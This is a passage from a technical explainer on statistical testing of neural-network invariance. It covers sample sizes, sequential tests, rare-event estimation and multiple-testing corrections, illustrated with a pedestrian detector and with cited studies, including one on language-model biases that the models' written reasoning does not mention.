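Let *q* be the 99th percentile of the score changes, so that a random pair has a 99% chance of a change below *q*. The probability that all 299 pairs change by less than *q* is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. In the other 95% of tests, the largest observed change is at least *q*. If the largest change among the 299 pairs is 0.083, the tester can report with 95% confidence that at least 99% of pairs drawn from the same distribution change by no more than 0.083.

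This method uses the same reasoning as the zero-failure plan, but it reports the largest change, 0.083, instead of only testing whether any change exceeds a preset tolerance. The developer's braking simulations justified a tolerance of 0.1, so the detector passes with no violations. Somebody whose system can tolerate only 0.09 can use the result too. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of changes. It also extends to samples with outliers, since the second-largest change among 473 pairs and the third-largest among 628 also bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. These sample sizes match those in the Clopper–Pearson table because both come from the same binomial calculation.

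The 299-pair result applies to only one end of the range. If the tester keeps the sign of each change and wants the range from the largest fall to the largest rise to cover 99% of pairs, 95% confidence takes 473 pairs, because the sample can miss more extreme changes at both ends. With 299 pairs, the confidence would be only about 80%. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses the one-ended formula for a range between a smallest and a largest value, so it overstates the confidence for a given sample.

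The same paper notes that Wilks's result gives no information about how large the remaining changes are. In the clothing test, the score could change by more than 0.083 in up to 1% of pairs, and by 0.9 in some of them. The paper tries to bound these larger changes with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The tester's simplest precaution is to ask what the car would do if the score fell to zero in 1% of pairs.

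The largest value can also be a loose bound. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, tested a small network whose random inputs included occasional extreme values. They wanted to show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of its outputs lay within 20,000 units of the origin. One method estimated the whole distribution of outputs with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and needed 3,800,452 samples. The other used the largest sampled value and needed 12,510. (Wilks's formula would have required only 6,905. They used a more general bound that also covers problems with several adjustable numbers.)

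Both methods confirmed the claim, but the large sample supported shrinking the limit to a radius of about 770, and the small one only to about 16,200. When extreme values are common, the largest of several thousand draws usually lies far beyond the 99.9th percentile. The tighter radius has a slightly weaker guarantee. It is certain to cover only 99.8% of outputs, because the estimated distribution may be off by 0.1 percentage points. A detector's score can't change by more than 1, so a limit based on its largest change can't be this loose. If one unusual pair changes far more than the rest, a plan based on the third-largest change among 628 pairs will usually give a lower limit.

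### Smaller samples through extra assumptions

Counting violations ignores how far each score moves. A pair whose score moves by 0.001 counts the same as one whose score moves by 0.099, although the first is much better evidence of invariance. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) tried to use this information in *CC-Cert*. They applied random rotations, brightness changes and similar transformations to one image at a time and bounded the probability that the predicted label would change.

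Let *Z* be the largest change in any class's probability and *d* half the lead of the top class over the runner-up. As in the earlier argument about label stability, the label can't change if *Z* is below *d*. For any positive number *t*,

P(*Z* ≥ *d*) ≤ E(e^(*tZ*)) / e^(*td*),

where E stands for the true average. The right-hand side is small if the changes are usually far below *d*. The true average is unknown, and a sample average may be too low. Pautov and colleagues therefore calculated the bound 30 times with 200 transformations each, kept the highest result and divided it by 0.9.

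They compared their method with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is a constant divided by *n* when none of *n* transformations changes the label. They noted that a Clopper–Pearson bound of 10⁻⁴ therefore needs at least 10,000 transformations. At 95% confidence, the constant is about 3, so it needs nearly 30,000. Their own method used 6,000 transformations per image and often produced bounds below 10⁻¹⁰, for which Clopper–Pearson would need about 30 billion. On a set of small photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, an ordinary network classified 91.2% of the unrotated images correctly. It classified 73.4% correctly at every rotation in a test grid, and 64.6% received a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

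The saving depends on assumptions about the distribution of e^(*tZ*), particularly that its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Rare, severe failures would break this assumption. If one transformation in 100,000 destroys the network's output, a sample of 6,000 has a 94% chance of containing no such case. The method could then report a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on the failure rate when the true rate is 10⁻⁵.

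Their results hint at this problem. In two experiments that combined scaling with brightness changes, slightly more images received a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ than stayed correct on the grid. If both figures refer to the same images, at least one image failed on the grid despite such a low bound. The failure might be confined to a very small part of the range, but a violated assumption seems more likely. Anyone using such a bound in a safety argument would have to defend the assumption with separate evidence, while the Clopper–Pearson bound requires no assumption about the sizes of the changes.

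Newer methods get more information from samples by also analyzing the network. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits a verification problem into branches and estimates each probability it needs from 100,000 independent samples. It aims for 99.99% confidence in the final verdict and reached that level on more than 99.5% of the problems it solved, counting those where time ran out first as solved. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. They then divide the input space and calculate a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

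These methods suit inputs with a known mathematical distribution, such as random noise around a given measurement, because a computer can then draw 100,000 samples with very little computation. Nobody knows such a distribution for street scenes with pedestrians, so for the clothing test, the tester still has to collect images and count.

### Ten edits of one photograph

The formulas assume that the pairs are independent, and testers can easily break this assumption. Recolouring a coat costs far less than collecting another street photograph, so a tester might take 30 photographs, recolour each coat in ten ways and report 300 pairs. But if the detector works well on a photograph because the person is close and well lit, it will probably pass on all ten pairs, and the last nine will add little evidence.

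Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. For *m* pairs per photograph,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, and effective sample size = *n* / design effect.

Here *ρ* is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike the results from the same photograph are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 pairs are equivalent to about 55 independent pairs. If all 300 pass, the upper 95% bound is about 5.3% rather than 1%. If *ρ* is 1, the effective sample is the 30 photographs and the bound is 9.5%.

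With 30 photographs and *ρ* = 0.5, recolouring each photograph more times brings the effective sample size closer to 60 but never above it. To reach an effective sample size of 299 with ten edits per photograph, the tester would need 165 photographs.

The same problem affects repeated runs of language models. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing such models, Chandrahas (2026) warns that the Clopper–Pearson method assumes independent items. Chandrahas cites an earlier finding that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so at a ratio of three, nine answers carry as much information as one independent answer.

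His library handles this by resampling whole groups of related results, which works well when the data contain some failures but doesn't help with a zero-failure plan. If no pair is a violation, no resample contains one either, and the calculated bound is zero. The tester also can't estimate *ρ* from a clean sample, because identical results don't show how failures would cluster.

A safer approach is to run one pair per photograph, or to make the photograph the unit of the test. In the second case, the tester recolours each coat in ten ways and counts the photograph as a failure if any of the ten pairs is a violation. If 299 independent photographs pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of photographs contain a violation among the ten colours. The violation rate per pair can't be higher than this share, so the original claim also follows, whatever the value of *ρ*.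 The tester also has to choose the photographs independently, because consecutive video frames and photographs of the same street on the same evening have the same problem as recoloured copies.

### Which pairs count

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the pairs. Chaudhary and colleagues, for example, put three kinds of random text in front of the same prompts about professions and calculated separate bounds for each kind. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the average bounds on the share of unbiased results were 93% to 100% with random strings of tokens, 90% to 99% with mixtures of known *jailbreaks* (texts written to bypass a model's safety training), and 73% to 89% with noise added to a jailbreak's internal numerical representation. All three results are valid, but none is an estimate for ordinary users, who type neither random tokens nor jailbreaks.

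Even with the right distribution, the violation rate is an average over conditions. Suppose one encounter in six happens at dusk, as before, but the detector has a violation rate of 3% at dusk and zero in daylight. Its overall rate is 0.5%, so it meets the 1% limit. A larger test makes this detector more likely to pass, because the claim about the average is true. If the safety argument also requires a limit of 1% at dusk, the tester has to state that limit separately and test it on 299 dusk pairs. A random sample of 299 pairs from all conditions would contain only about 50 from dusk, and 50 pairs without a violation support a bound of only 5.8%.

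The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every violation, which is harder when judging free text than when comparing two scores. In the tests with the profession prompts, the automatic bias detector used by Chaudhary and colleagues agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases, so the bounds apply to how often the detector flags bias rather than how often people would. If a check catches only 80% of violations, 299 pairs with no detected violations support a limit on the violation rate of 1.25% instead of 1%.

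Pairs that a tester finds by searching for failures don't belong in the formula. Like the colour patches in the laptop study, they are chosen for being difficult, so they don't measure how often failures happen. Any violations among them are still real faults, even if a random sample contains none, so the tester should report both results.

The formula still applies when a program searches for violations within each image, provided the images are chosen at random. The tester could draw 299 photographs at random and have the program try 200 coat colours in each. If it finds no violations, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the same search would find a violation in fewer than 1% of photographs. The claim is about photographs rather than individual pairs.

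Developers can also bias the sample by reusing it. If the detector fails on some images, they may add those images to the training data, retrain, and run the same 299 pairs again. The second run will probably show no failures, but the pairs are no longer a random sample for testing the new detector, because it was trained on images chosen from them. The retrained detector therefore needs a fresh sample.

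## Testing in stages and estimating rare violations

The sample sizes so far apply when the tester chooses the number of pairs beforehand and checks the result once. Testers often prefer to stop early when a detector is clearly good or bad and continue when the result is close, which requires a stopping rule that accounts for the extra checks. Very rare violations need different methods, because at a rate of one in a million even the best stopping rule requires millions of pairs.

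### Why "test until it passes" fails

In the earlier example, a second chance at 473 pairs raised the probability of passing a detector at the 1% limit from 5% to 7.6%. Adding the plans for 628 and 773 pairs raises it to 9.3% and then 10.7%. This amounts to recalculating the Clopper–Pearson bound after every pair and stopping once it falls to 1%. The tester would still report 95% confidence, although the test's error rate has more than doubled.

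The chance keeps growing as the tester adds pairs. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a detector exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually if the tester never stops.

The simplest repair is to set the number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in one version of its verification tool. The method works because the chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the chances at each look. With four looks, each gets 1.25%, and the detector needs 437 clean pairs instead of 299 to pass at the first look.

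### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which allows a decision after every observation. The tester names a bad violation rate, here the 1% limit, and a good one, say 0.1%. After each pair, the tester updates the ratio

probability of the results if the rate is 1% / probability of the results if the rate is 0.1%.

The ratio starts at 1. Each clean pair multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the detector passes when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 and fails when it rises to 19. With *k* violations, the number of clean pairs needed to pass is therefore

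(ln 19 + *k* ln 10) / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 325.4 + 254.4*k*.

A detector with no violations passes after 326 pairs, and each violation adds about 254 clean pairs to the requirement. One violation alone cannot fail the detector. A second violation fails it if it occurs within the first 185 pairs, and a third fails it if it occurs within the first 440.

The tester must run 27 more clean pairs than the zero-failure plan requires, but can continue after a violation. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% passes about 98% of the time and needs about 410 pairs on average. The fixed plan with similar error rates, which allows two violations in 628 pairs, always needs all 628. A detector at the 1% limit usually fails, and its test takes about 250 pairs on average.

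The test takes longest for detectors whose rate is between the two. At 0.4%, it needs about 550 pairs on average, and some runs take far more because the test has no maximum length. A tester with a limited budget has to set a maximum number of pairs beforehand and count any test that reaches it as not passed.

Wald's boundaries are also slightly approximate. The actual chance of false acceptance here is about 5.1%, because the ratio usually lands very close to the lower boundary. Lowering that boundary from 1/19 to 1/20 guarantees that the chance is at most 5%, and raises the number of pairs needed to pass without violations to 332. The guarantee holds for every true rate of 1% or more. The good rate of 0.1% is only a planning value, so a poor guess makes the test longer or fails more good detectors but doesn't pass more bad ones.

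### A few planned looks

Checking after every pair may be impractical if people have to inspect the edited images in batches. *Group-sequential* tests, which are common in clinical trials, allow a few looks at planned sample sizes. The best-known boundaries come from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, who proposed in 1979 to demand very strong evidence early and nearly the usual amount at the end. At look *k* of *K*, the test statistic has to exceed

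*C* √(*K*/*k*),

where *C* is chosen to give the required overall error rate. For four looks and a one-sided error rate of 5%, *C* is about 1.73, and the error levels at the four looks are 0.03%, 0.7%, 2.3% and 4.2%. They add up to more than 5%, but the looks share data, so their errors overlap.

The formula assumes that the test statistic follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when violations are rare. The tester can keep the four error levels and use exact binomial probabilities instead. For the 1% limit and looks at every 300 pairs, the detector passes if it has at most this many violations:

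| Pairs so far | Violations allowed | Violations allowed in a single 5% test of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | cannot pass yet | 0 |
| 600 | 0 | 1 |
| 900 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,200 | 5 | 6 |

The total chance of false acceptance is at most 4.3%. Looking early reduces the number of violations permitted at the end by only one, but the first look cannot produce a pass, because even 300 pairs without a violation are too few to meet a 0.03% error level. A detector with a true violation rate of 0.1% passes at 600 pairs about 55% of the time, and almost always by 900.

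### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A *confidence sequence* gives a new bound after each pair, and all the bounds hold at once with the stated confidence. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the current bound.

One way to build such a sequence is to treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that the violation rate is *v*. The tester starts with capital of 1 and, after each pair, multiplies it by

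1 − *λ*(*Y* − *v*),

where *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean pair, and *λ* is the stake, chosen before seeing the result. If the true rate is *v*, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality says that capital in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the tester can reject *v* with 95% confidence, regardless of when that happens.

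With *v* = 0.01 and *λ* = 10/11, a clean pair multiplies the capital by about 1.009 and a violation multiplies it by 0.1. These are the reciprocals of the multipliers in Wald's test, so his test with the 1/20 boundary is one particular bet. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, builds its confidence sequence from products of the same form and lets the stake vary from step to step.

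A single fixed stake works best if the tester has guessed the true rate well. One version of *ProCerDCL* avoids the guess by averaging over many possible rates. With its formula, the clothing test needs 680 clean pairs to bring the bound down to 1% at 95% confidence, more than twice as many as the zero-failure plan, but the tester doesn't have to plan when to look at the results or name a good rate.

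The formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling a model's answers until an interval for the violation rate lies entirely on one side of the limit. The stopping rule is sensible, but the paper's interval is too narrow to hold at every sample size. If the true rate is 50%, the interval is certain to miss it eventually. The error probably matters little for rates near 1%, where intervals of this kind are much wider than necessary.

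### Sequential tests of neural networks

Baluta and colleagues brought staged testing to neural networks with PROVERO. The simplest alternative to this tool needed over 55 million samples to compare a rate with a threshold of 10%. PROVERO starts with tests that need few samples. In their example, the true rate is 30%, so the first test, which checks whether the rate is below 3% or above 6%, can't show that it is below the threshold. The second test checks whether the rate is below 15% or above 25%, and shows that it is above the threshold after 4,246 samples in total. If neither test gives an answer, PROVERO halves the gap between the two rates in each test and tries again closer to the threshold. It divides the permitted error among all the tests it might run.

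Sample counts are still large when the threshold is near the true rate. Testing three large image classifiers with a threshold of 0.1% and a band of 0.1 percentage points took about 650,000 samples per image on average. A zero-failure plan for the same threshold at 99% confidence needs only 4,603 samples, but failing it wouldn't show that the rate is above the threshold.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had a stronger reason to save samples. The parameters of a Bayesian neural network are random, so each sample was a complete network that they had to verify formally. They recalculated the required sample size after each one, because rates near 0 or 1 take fewer samples to estimate. By their formula, if an interim interval puts the rate below 2%, estimating it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence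 takes about 1,800 samples instead of 18,445 (with one percentage point of the 5% error probability reserved for the interim interval). The guarantee holds only if the interim interval remains valid when checked repeatedly, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, replaced the fixed-sample version of Hoeffding's inequality with an adaptive one that holds at every sample size. They rotated, recoloured or blurred an image at random and counted a violation when the change in scores reached half the top class's lead. They wanted to show that at most 5% of the transformations were violations, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰. For four large image classifiers, the average number of samples per image ranged from 2,420 to 9,950. Blurring needed the fewest samples, probably because most images clearly failed that test early.

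Most of these extra samples are due to the inequality they chose rather than the option to stop early. By their formula, an image without violations needs about 6,900 samples to pass. A zero-failure plan with the same limit and error probability needs 449, and the confidence sequence from *ProCerDCL* needs 522. The difference is far larger for the clothing test.

| Method (1% limit, 95% confidence) | Clean pairs needed to pass | When the tester may stop |
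|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure plan | 299 | at 299 pairs |
| Wald's test, 1/20 boundary | 332 | at either boundary |
| O'Brien–Fleming, four looks | 600 | at a planned look |
| Confidence sequence from *ProCerDCL* | 680 | at any time |
| Adaptive Hoeffding bound from *PRoA* | about 62,900 | at any time |

*ProCerDCL* is a direct successor to PROVERO. It checks whether a *compiler*, software that translates a network into efficient code for a particular chip, changes the network's predictions. This is an invariance test in which the compilation is the attribute. The tool runs one sequential test and can return "yes", "no" or "inconclusive". *ProCerDCL* is stricter than PROVERO when the rate lies in the narrow band above the threshold. PROVERO may answer "yes" or "no" there, but *ProCerDCL* counts both answers as errors. Even so, PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as *ProCerDCL* in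 matched comparisons on four combinations of network and data.

Li and colleagues ran 840 checks on different combinations of image and compiler, with a threshold of 0.1%. Of these, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive. Each verdict covers only random noise around one image, so the 817 passes don't show how often the compiled networks would differ on new photographs.

### Importance sampling

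Suppose the limit is one violation in a million pairs. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 3 million clean pairs to show that a detector meets it. *Importance sampling* can reduce this number by testing the dangerous inputs more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three steps:

1. Draw inputs from a new distribution *Q* that makes the suspected violations common.
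2. Record which inputs are violations.
3. Multiply each violation by *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), its probability under the real distribution *D* divided by its probability under *Q*, and average over all inputs.

In the clothing test, suppose one coat in 1,000 closely matches its background, and the detector fails on 1% of these coats and on no others. The violation rate is 10⁻⁵, so a plain sample of 10,000 pairs would probably contain no violations. The tester instead draws 5,000 pairs with matching coats and 5,000 with other coats. The first group contains about 50 violations, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 10⁻⁵.

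The estimate depends on finding no violations among the other 5,000 pairs. A single one would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴. Even if there are none, the rule of three only puts the rate for ordinary coats below about 0.06%, which is sixty times the estimate. The tester therefore can't claim a rate near 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence without other evidence that ordinary coats are safe.

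Mangal and colleagues proposed to obtain this evidence from formal analysis. Their method first calculates a region guaranteed to contain all violations, along with many harmless inputs, and then samples only inside it to estimate how much of it consists of violations. They presented the method without experiments, and the first step requires access to the network's parameters. Importance sampling also works poorly for inputs with many dimensions, according to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Small mismatches between *D* and *Q* in each of thousands of pixels multiply into very large differences in weight, so a few samples can determine the result.

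### Multilevel splitting

In that paper, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues instead adapted *multilevel splitting*, which approaches rare violations through a series of less rare events. It needs a score *s*(*x*) that measures how close an input is to a violation and reaches zero when one occurs. For label changes, they used the output for the strongest other class minus the output for the original class, which is negative while the label stays the same. For the clothing test, *s*(*x*) could be |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| − 0.1, the change in the detector's score minus the tolerance.

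Their procedure works as follows.

1. Draw *N* inputs from the stated distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set the first level so that 10% of the inputs score at or above it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are *N* inputs again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. The steps follow the Metropolis–Hastings method, which keeps the inputs distributed as they would be in the real distribution above that level.
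5. Set a higher level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The violation probability is the product of the shares that survived:

P(*s* ≥ 0) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ 0 | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁).

If 10% survive at each of five levels and 30% of the last group are violations, the estimated violation rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁶. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample.

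Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the two methods' estimates agreed where both could produce one.

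The small steps need a lot of computation. The main setting used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, so each level took about 10 million network evaluations. At a violation rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, plain sampling with the same total number of evaluations would find more than 150 violations and give a similarly accurate estimate. Splitting has the advantage at much lower rates, such as 10⁻¹², where it needs about 120 million evaluations and plain sampling would need roughly 100 trillion for the same accuracy.

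The result is an estimate rather than an upper confidence bound. It is correct on average if the small steps produce perfect samples at each level and the score varies continuously. Webb and colleagues repeated each estimate 30 times and reported very small standard errors. Baluta and colleagues object that the method doesn't let the user specify a confidence level, which a pass criterion requires. The method stops and returns zero if a run's estimate falls below a preset minimum, so a zero doesn't prove that violations are absent.

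### When rare-event estimates go wrong

Splitting needs a score that rises gradually towards a violation. A record of whether the decision changed doesn't work, because it has no intermediate values. A continuous score can also fail. Suppose the detector's score barely changes for nearly all coats but collapses for one narrow range of orange. The inputs with the highest splitting scores at the first level are then no closer to that orange than the others, and the search moves in the wrong direction.

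A second group of violations can also go unnoticed. Suppose one group has a gradual slope leading to it and a total probability of 10⁻⁹, and another has no slope around it and a probability of 10⁻⁶. A run that starts with 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the second group, and there is about a 74% chance that all 30 repeated runs miss it. The runs could then produce similar estimates near 10⁻⁹ although the true rate is a thousand times higher, so a small standard error doesn't rule out a large underestimate.

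At such low rates, ordinary output noise also matters. When Li and colleagues evaluated the same inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256, one compiled network changed its decision on 4 of 25,088 inputs. That is about 160 in a million, far above a limit of one in a million.

Both rare-event methods also need an explicit probability model. Importance sampling uses the probabilities in its weights, and splitting uses them to decide which steps to accept. Such a model is easy to specify for random noise, where methods such as *BaB-prob* can also bound the probability of a violation by analysing the network directly. For clothing, the tester could describe each coat by its hue, saturation and brightness, and estimate how common each combination is from photographs of real pedestrians. If the model gives fluorescent yellow a probability of one in a million, but road workers raise it to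 one in a hundred on some routes, the estimated rate of violations involving yellow coats will be 10,000 times too low for those routes.

No comparable formula exists for streets, poses and light, so the tester can apply splitting only to the colours within each photograph. The number of photographs then limits how low a bound the tester can claim, as it does when a program searches within each image. Even if 299 randomly chosen photographs all have violation rates below 10⁻⁹, the detector might fail for every coat colour in nearly 1% of other photographs, so the bound on its overall violation rate is still about 1%.

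## Testing many attributes at once

The methods so far test one attribute. The invented detector's specification lists 50, from clothing colour to umbrellas and rucksacks, and each additional test adds another chance of a wrong conclusion. Whether the tester has to correct for this depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to show that the detector relies on at least one of the attributes needs a correction, while a manufacturer who releases the detector only if all 50 attributes pass does not need one.

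### False alarms in difference tests

Suppose none of the 50 attributes really affects the detector, so any flips are random noise. If the tester runs McNemar's test on each attribute at the 5% level, 2.5 of the tests will give a false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. This is the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false conclusion of a given kind across a set of tests.

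*Bonferroni's method* divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so with 50 tests the tester flags an attribute only if its p-value is at most 0.05/50 = 0.001. The family-wise error rate is at most the sum, 50 × 0.001 = 5%, as when a tester divides the error among several looks. Hemerik (2026) shows in *Multiple Testing* that this bound holds however the tests are correlated.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never flags fewer attributes. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, then 0.05/48, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

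The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged attributes that are false alarms, if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. The tester compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with *i* × 0.05/50, finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that attribute and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose these are the seven smallest p-values, and the other 43 are above 0.05.

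| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| 0.00103 | 0.001 | 0.00104 | 0.003 |
| 0.0042 | 0.001 | 0.00106 | 0.004 |
| 0.0048 | 0.001 | 0.00109 | 0.005 |
| 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.006 |
| 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.00114 | 0.007 |

Without a correction, the tester would flag all seven. Bonferroni's method flags two, Holm's three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. Benjamini–Hochberg includes the attribute with a p-value of 0.0042, which misses its own threshold, because the next attribute, at 0.0048, meets its threshold. Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is often small. When Hemerik tested 279 possible influences on house prices, both methods flagged the same 36. Some papers, such as *Plausible but Not Valid*, report Holm-adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly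 with 5%. The adjusted value for the third attribute in the table would be 0.00103 × 48 ≈ 0.049.

All three corrections make it easier to miss real reliance on an attribute. Suppose changing clothing colour flips the output in 2% of 5,000 pairs, and 65% of those flips go from detected to missed. McNemar's test finds this effect about 85% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 40% of the time at Bonferroni's 0.1% level. Getting back to 85% takes about twice as many pairs.

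*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a correction is not always needed, because running 50 tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm but not the chance that any particular test gives one. A tester who asks only about clothing colour can therefore test it at 5%, regardless of the other 49 attributes. This is right if the tester chose clothing colour beforehand. But if the tester reports it because it was one of the few significant results out of 50, the 5% no longer describes how often such reports are wrong. In the example with no real effects, every reported attribute would be a false alarm.

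### A search for unlisted attributes

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used these methods without starting from a list of attributes. They looked for attributes that change a language model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as justification in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on three tasks: hiring (1,336 résumés), loan approval (2,500 applications) and university admissions (1,500 applications).

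1. Sort the inputs for a task into 10 groups, take three from each, and have a language model suggest attributes that might influence a decision. This model saw only the 30 inputs, not the decisions.
2. Have another model write two versions of each input, one with more of the attribute and one with less, for example in formal and casual language. A third model then rejects attributes whose edits change too much else. In hiring, it rejected 167 of 260 suggestions, including résumé length, because the shorter résumés also left out achievements.
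3. Discard attributes that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. Run McNemar's test on 200 pairs, then on progressively larger samples. Drop an attribute if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%, or if the model cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips.

For the last step, they divided the 5% error by the number of attributes that entered testing, typically 30 to 190 per model, and used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for the early looks. That number included attributes they later dropped, which is necessary because those could also have produced false alarms.

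They found 52 significant effects, using 766 to 2,500 pairs per attribute. Most were net shifts of 3 to 5 percentage points, and the average was 3.4. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. In one of the largest, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority loan applicants 6 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated a janitor's income of $156,564 as a possible sign of fraud when he was described as Caucasian, and as a strength when he was described as African American. Stopping early reduced the number of pairs per attribute by about 40% and the total cost from roughly $7,500 to $5,000.

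To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants in 40 ways, and the procedure found 34 of them. The other six also had statistically significant effects, but the procedure misclassified them as mentioned by the model.

Two of the reported statistics need care. Only 35 of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the method for the intervals assumes two independent samples, while McNemar's test uses the pairing. In a separate comparison with an earlier benchmark, the study tested 281 attributes, which gives a threshold of 0.05/281 ≈ 0.00018, but it reports one result as significant with a p-value of 0.001, which is above that threshold.

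### Why a non-significant attribute hasn't passed

The study's results tables mark many attributes "n.s.", for "not significant". The label also covers attributes that the search never suggested for the model in question, so it does not show that an attribute has no effect on the model's output.

Even for tested attributes, the search could easily miss real effects. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a threshold near 0.001, it had an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 4 to 5 points, and less chance of detecting smaller ones. In a follow-up, Arcuschin and colleagues tested nine attributes on all the résumés with Gemma 3 12B, using three separately generated sets of edits. Five attributes that hadn't been significant shifted acceptance by 0.9 to 3.1 points, always in the same direction. Four that had been significant in an earlier run shifted it by 0.2 to 2.6 points, so earlier significance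 didn't separate large effects from small ones. When they repeated the whole loan search five times for the same model, they found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

McNemar's test also does not detect flips that balance out, and between 5% and 20% of pairs in the study flipped. Even at 5%, or 125 flips in 2,500 pairs, the upper 95% bound on the flip rate is about 5.8%, so the attribute would fail a 1% violation limit even if the flips balanced out.

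Correcting for many tests makes non-significance even weaker evidence of invariance. Among the 281 attributes, presenting an applicant as African American had a p-value of 0.002, which would be strong evidence of an effect in a single test. After the correction, it was "not significant", and the study presents the lack of significant demographic effects as a stronger negative result than finding effects that the model openly mentions. But testing 280 other attributes doesn't remove the evidence that this one has an effect. If non-significance counted as a pass, a developer could make every attribute more likely to pass by adding a few hundred irrelevant ones.

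### When release requires every attribute to pass

Suppose the manufacturer runs the 299-pair zero-failure plan for each of the 50 attributes and releases the detector only if all of them pass. Each plan has up to a 5% chance of false acceptance, but these chances don't add up across attributes the way the chances of false alarms do.

Let *A*ᵢ be the event that attribute *i* passes. Suppose the detector shouldn't be released, because at least one attribute, number *j*, has a violation rate above 1%. Then

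P(release) = P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*₅₀) ≤ P(*A*ⱼ) ≤ 5%.

The first inequality holds because release requires attribute *j* to pass along with all the others, and several events can't all happen more often than any one of them does. The second is the guarantee of attribute *j*'s own test. The tester doesn't need to know which attribute is the bad one, and the results can be correlated in any way. (Whether 1% for each of 50 attributes is acceptable in total is a separate question, which depends on the hazard target.)

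*Familial inference* (2022) credits this *intersection-union test* to the statistician Roger Berger, who introduced it in 1982. The chance of false release is highest, close to 5%, when one attribute is just above the limit and the other 49 never cause violations. False release becomes less likely when more attributes exceed the limit. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that with two independent tests, the chance of wrongly passing both is the square of the chance of wrongly passing one, here 0.25%.

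*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions that, because the test is so strict, researchers may even relax the error level of each test to improve the chance of success. This would be a bad idea for the detector, because with a 20% error level per test, a detector with a single bad attribute could pass up to 20% of the time.

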